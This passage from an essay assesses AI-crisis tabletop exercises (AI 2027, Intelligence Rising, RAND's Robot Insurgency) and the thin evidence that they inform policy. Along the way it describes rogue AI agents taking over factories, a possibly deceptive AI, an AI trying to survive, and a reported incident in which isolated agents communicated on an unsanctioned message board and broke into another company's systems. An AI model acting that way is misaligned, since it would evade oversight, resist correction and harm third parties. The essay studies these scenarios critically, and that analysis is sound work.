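The political premises have held up less well. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority in mid-2026. In August, the organisers wrote that this didn't seem to have happened. They still thought 12% was a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. One index put Chinese models about four months behind, though the organisers suspected the true gap was larger. In the game, China is close behind because it has stolen an AI. Without a theft, it might start from a weaker position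 than the game gives it.

The organisers also assumed that major government intervention was unlikely before anyone built an automated research engineer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the models didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the President's executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement.

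By the organisers' estimates, nobody had automated the work of a research engineer by then. In August, Kokotajlo thought that AI was making coding about twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. So the June action counts against the premise if it was a major intervention. The organisers could fairly say that they had something bigger in mind, since the action lasted less than three weeks and restricted access to finished models, which is much less drastic than halting research or taking over a company. But forcing a leading company to withdraw its best products is still a significant step, and it happened ten months before the date when players can first act. Anyone playing the President in a new game should know that the government has already done this once and could try it again in the first round.

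## Evidence that such exercises inform or prepare people

Calling the exercise useful could mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence. For example, players might enjoy a game but learn nothing true from it, or they might work out a sensible plan in a game with an absurd ending.

| What "useful" could mean | Evidence it would need | What exists for the AI 2027 exercise |
|---|---|---|
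| Players find it instructive | Answers from everyone who played, including the bored | The organisers' word that many did, and a handful of mostly favourable accounts |
| It reveals considerations that players had missed | A record of what players thought beforehand, and a check that the new ideas are sound | Players' recollections, a few of them specific enough to check |
| Its outcomes predict real behaviour | Forecasts that players wrote down before the events, with the misses counted | General descriptions of outcomes, and an occasional match with events |
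| It makes officials act better in a crisis | A comparison between officials who have played and similar ones who haven't | Apparently nothing |

The AI Futures Project doesn't appear to have published a data set of its games, an after-action report, or a survey of players before and after. Even a one-page summary of each game, with the players' backgrounds, the alignment roll, the main rulings and the ending, would let outsiders see which outcomes recur and with what sort of players. The group offers $100 to anyone who finds an error in its written work and at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast, but outsiders can't check the games for errors without a published record.

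Two similar exercises have left fuller records.

### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI. It grew out of a three-person role-play in 2017 that included Shahar Avin of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, that first attempt did not end well. In the structured version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn represents two years, and games often span more than a decade. Every turn, each team commits to two policy actions and divides its research effort among possible advances without knowing the other teams' choices. The facilitator then resolves all the choices at once.

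*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. In a structured elicitation, a specialist asked the facilitators what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. The results are therefore the judgments of three experienced people rather than a count of what happened in the games.

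The facilitators reported that races to build advanced AI were destabilising and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments'. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Cybersecurity was critical, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

A preprint of the same study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), gives several reasons for caution. Report forms exist for only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they deliberately made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality. Groups found the game by word of mouth, so players tended to come from circles already interested in AI strategy and risk. In at least 25 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training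 to do so.

None of this shows what the players learned. CSER describes surveys before and after the game and promises publications "shortly", and Gruetzemacher and colleagues called the evaluation forthcoming in February 2025. Nearly two years later, it doesn't seem to have been published. If it is, what it measures will matter, because one of the game's stated aims is to make the risks of transformative AI "feel more plausible", and a player who becomes more worried meets that aim whether or not the worry is justified.

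### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND, an American policy research organisation, designed its exercise to find out what the US government would need in an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, the first in spring 2025. The players act as senior members of the National Security Council who must agree on advice to the President, and the facilitator chairs their meeting as National Security Advisor. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation from the players.

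In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The players' advice depended on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If it was China, they wanted an assertive response that would forestall a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They thought it would be very difficult to do both, so they wanted a faster way to trace attacks that use AI. Meanwhile, they looked for measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

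All four groups also wanted to be able to shut down particular machines without shutting down everything, and thought the government was poorly equipped to do this. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. The two groups that discussed what to tell the public couldn't agree on what civilians should do. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

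Smith and colleagues call this an initial view and say their list of needs isn't exhaustive. They made small changes to the scenario between runs, and they won't judge which policies are best until they have run it many more times. The second turn currently follows a script whatever the players recommend in the first, so little depends on a facilitator's rulings, but nobody finds out whether a recommendation would have worked. They plan to give some later players the capabilities that earlier ones asked for, to see whether these help.

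Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials. All 11 players in one run were officials, compared with only one of the 12 in another, yet both groups wanted better attribution, targeted shutdowns and cooperation with China. This is modest evidence that well-informed outsiders can spot the same gaps as officials, at least when both hear the same briefing and start from the same suggested courses of action.

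RAND has since run more exercises of this type. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, on a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using an AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the company that made it. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how risky its model was.

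That last difficulty resembles the one Labenz's safety teams had with a possibly deceptive AI. The European officials faced a simpler problem, since their model was only being misused, but they still had no independent way to judge it.

### Where the exercises agree

Cyberattacks matter in all three exercises, largely because the designers built them in. The AI 2027 games open with a stolen AI, Intelligence Rising gives each team a score for "cyber power", and RAND wrote a cyberattack into Robot Insurgency.

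Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that Intelligence Rising "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition. But the game casts its players as rivals in something like a race, so it can only show how people behave once they are in one. Players of Intelligence Rising often have a decade or more of game time, and competition still causes instability, so the instability in the AI 2027 games probably doesn't come only from their late start.

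The shared finding that international agreements are fragile is more interesting, because no rule in any of these exercises requires it. Agreements in Intelligence Rising came under strain, Mowshowitz doubted that the pause in his game was rigid enough, and the European officials found negotiations too slow for the crisis. Shared beliefs could still explain part of this. Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise both draw heavily on people who already think about AI risk, and many of them probably expect treaties to be fragile before they play. The European officials are less likely to have expected this, but their scenario left them little time to negotiate.

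The exercises differ most over China. RAND's players considered Chinese cooperation vital once they knew they were dealing with a rogue AI, while most accounts of the AI 2027 games describe conflict between the US and China. One likely reason is that all of RAND's players are American, so nobody can turn down an offer to cooperate on China's behalf. RAND's AI is also openly attacking the whole world, which gives the two governments a common enemy, whereas in the AI 2027 games they may not know they have one.

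### What role-play can show

Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a 2020 review by the wargaming researcher Bartels, which sorts games that inform policy into four types. Some are used to draw out experts' ideas of how a problem works, and others to compare decisions under different conditions, find new options, or judge players against a standard. The AI 2027 exercise is mostly the first type. For example, Labenz's group put America's chance of winning a war over Taiwan at about even. That estimate is worth knowing as a record of what some people at an AI conference believed about the war.

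Kwa's two games almost amount to a comparison, since one had a cautious American government and the other a cautious Chinese one. A proper comparison would also hold the AI's goals fixed and repeat each version several times. To show that the exercise prepares officials, the organisers would need to score players against a standard, and there is no sign in the public accounts that anyone does this.

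Role-play by people who aren't officials can reveal the pressures of a position. Whoever plays the President will find that too many people want attention at once, and that an offer to win a war is hard to refuse. But an amateur president has half an hour to decide and nothing to lose, so the decision is weak evidence of what a real president would do. The agreement between RAND's groups doesn't solve this problem, because it was about what players wanted to have available, and people can agree on that and still make very different choices.

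There is less research on whether games improve later decisions than their long use would suggest. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found relatively little academic work on wargames in organisations, and much of the knowledge about wargames stays inside military universities and think tanks. The best-known success they cite is Shell, which used scenario planning to come through the 1973 oil crisis better than its competitors. This suggests that preparing for several possible futures can help, but it is only one company, and scenario planning doesn't require anyone to play a role.

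Players' own reports have a further weakness, since people who sign up for an exercise about AI catastrophe are rarely a random sample. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates this by comparing 89 people's survey answers before and after an event at Harvard that involved no game. Before the event, 93% already agreed that existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that it destroys humanity or its future, should be a global priority. Their average estimate of that risk rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it.

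If a tabletop exercise drew the same crowd and produced the same rise, it would have done no better than the event, and nobody could tell from the figures whether people's views had become more accurate. A more useful survey would ask players before and after a game which dangers they would prepare for and what they would do about them. People who hadn't seen the game could then judge whether the later answers were better. Comparing the players with a second group that spent the same four hours reading and discussing the scenario would show how much the role-play adds.

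### One match with events

In his June 2025 account of his game, Adler stressed the danger of AIs communicating with one another without human monitoring. OpenAI agents did something similar during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR reported in August that agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that many of them had taken part in breaking into another company's systems.

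Adler was right to worry about this, but it's harder to give the exercise much credit, because an AI researcher who had never played might well have named the same danger. Adler's AI was also trying to survive, while the OpenAI agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. And the incident happened nine months before the game's starting date, without a superhuman coder or an international crisis.

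A game also produces many lessons, and it's easy to remember only the one that came true. The match would be stronger evidence if Adler's whole group had written down their forecasts, with probabilities, and someone had later checked all of them. If those forecasts then beat the forecasts of similar people who had only read *AI 2027*, that would be good evidence that playing helps people anticipate events.

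### Influence on policy

Wargames have long influenced policy, according to the Hoover Institution's *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), so this exercise could plausibly have done so too. Its clearest influence is on the proposals of its organisers, the AI Futures Project. Their *AI 2040* lists tabletop exercises among the things that informed Plan A, along with experience at OpenAI and conversations with experts at AI companies.

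Congressional staffers have played, but there seems to be no public record tracing a law, executive order or agency decision to a game. If an official read *AI 2027* and acted on it, that would be evidence of the story's influence, not the exercise's. The lack of a record isn't strong evidence that the games have no effect, because a staffer who asks a better question at a hearing after playing may never mention the game.

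RAND's approach makes influence easier to look for because its players asked for specific things, such as a back channel to Beijing and a way to shut down compromised machines. In a few years, anyone can check whether the government has set these up. If it has, someone would still have to show that the exercise contributed.
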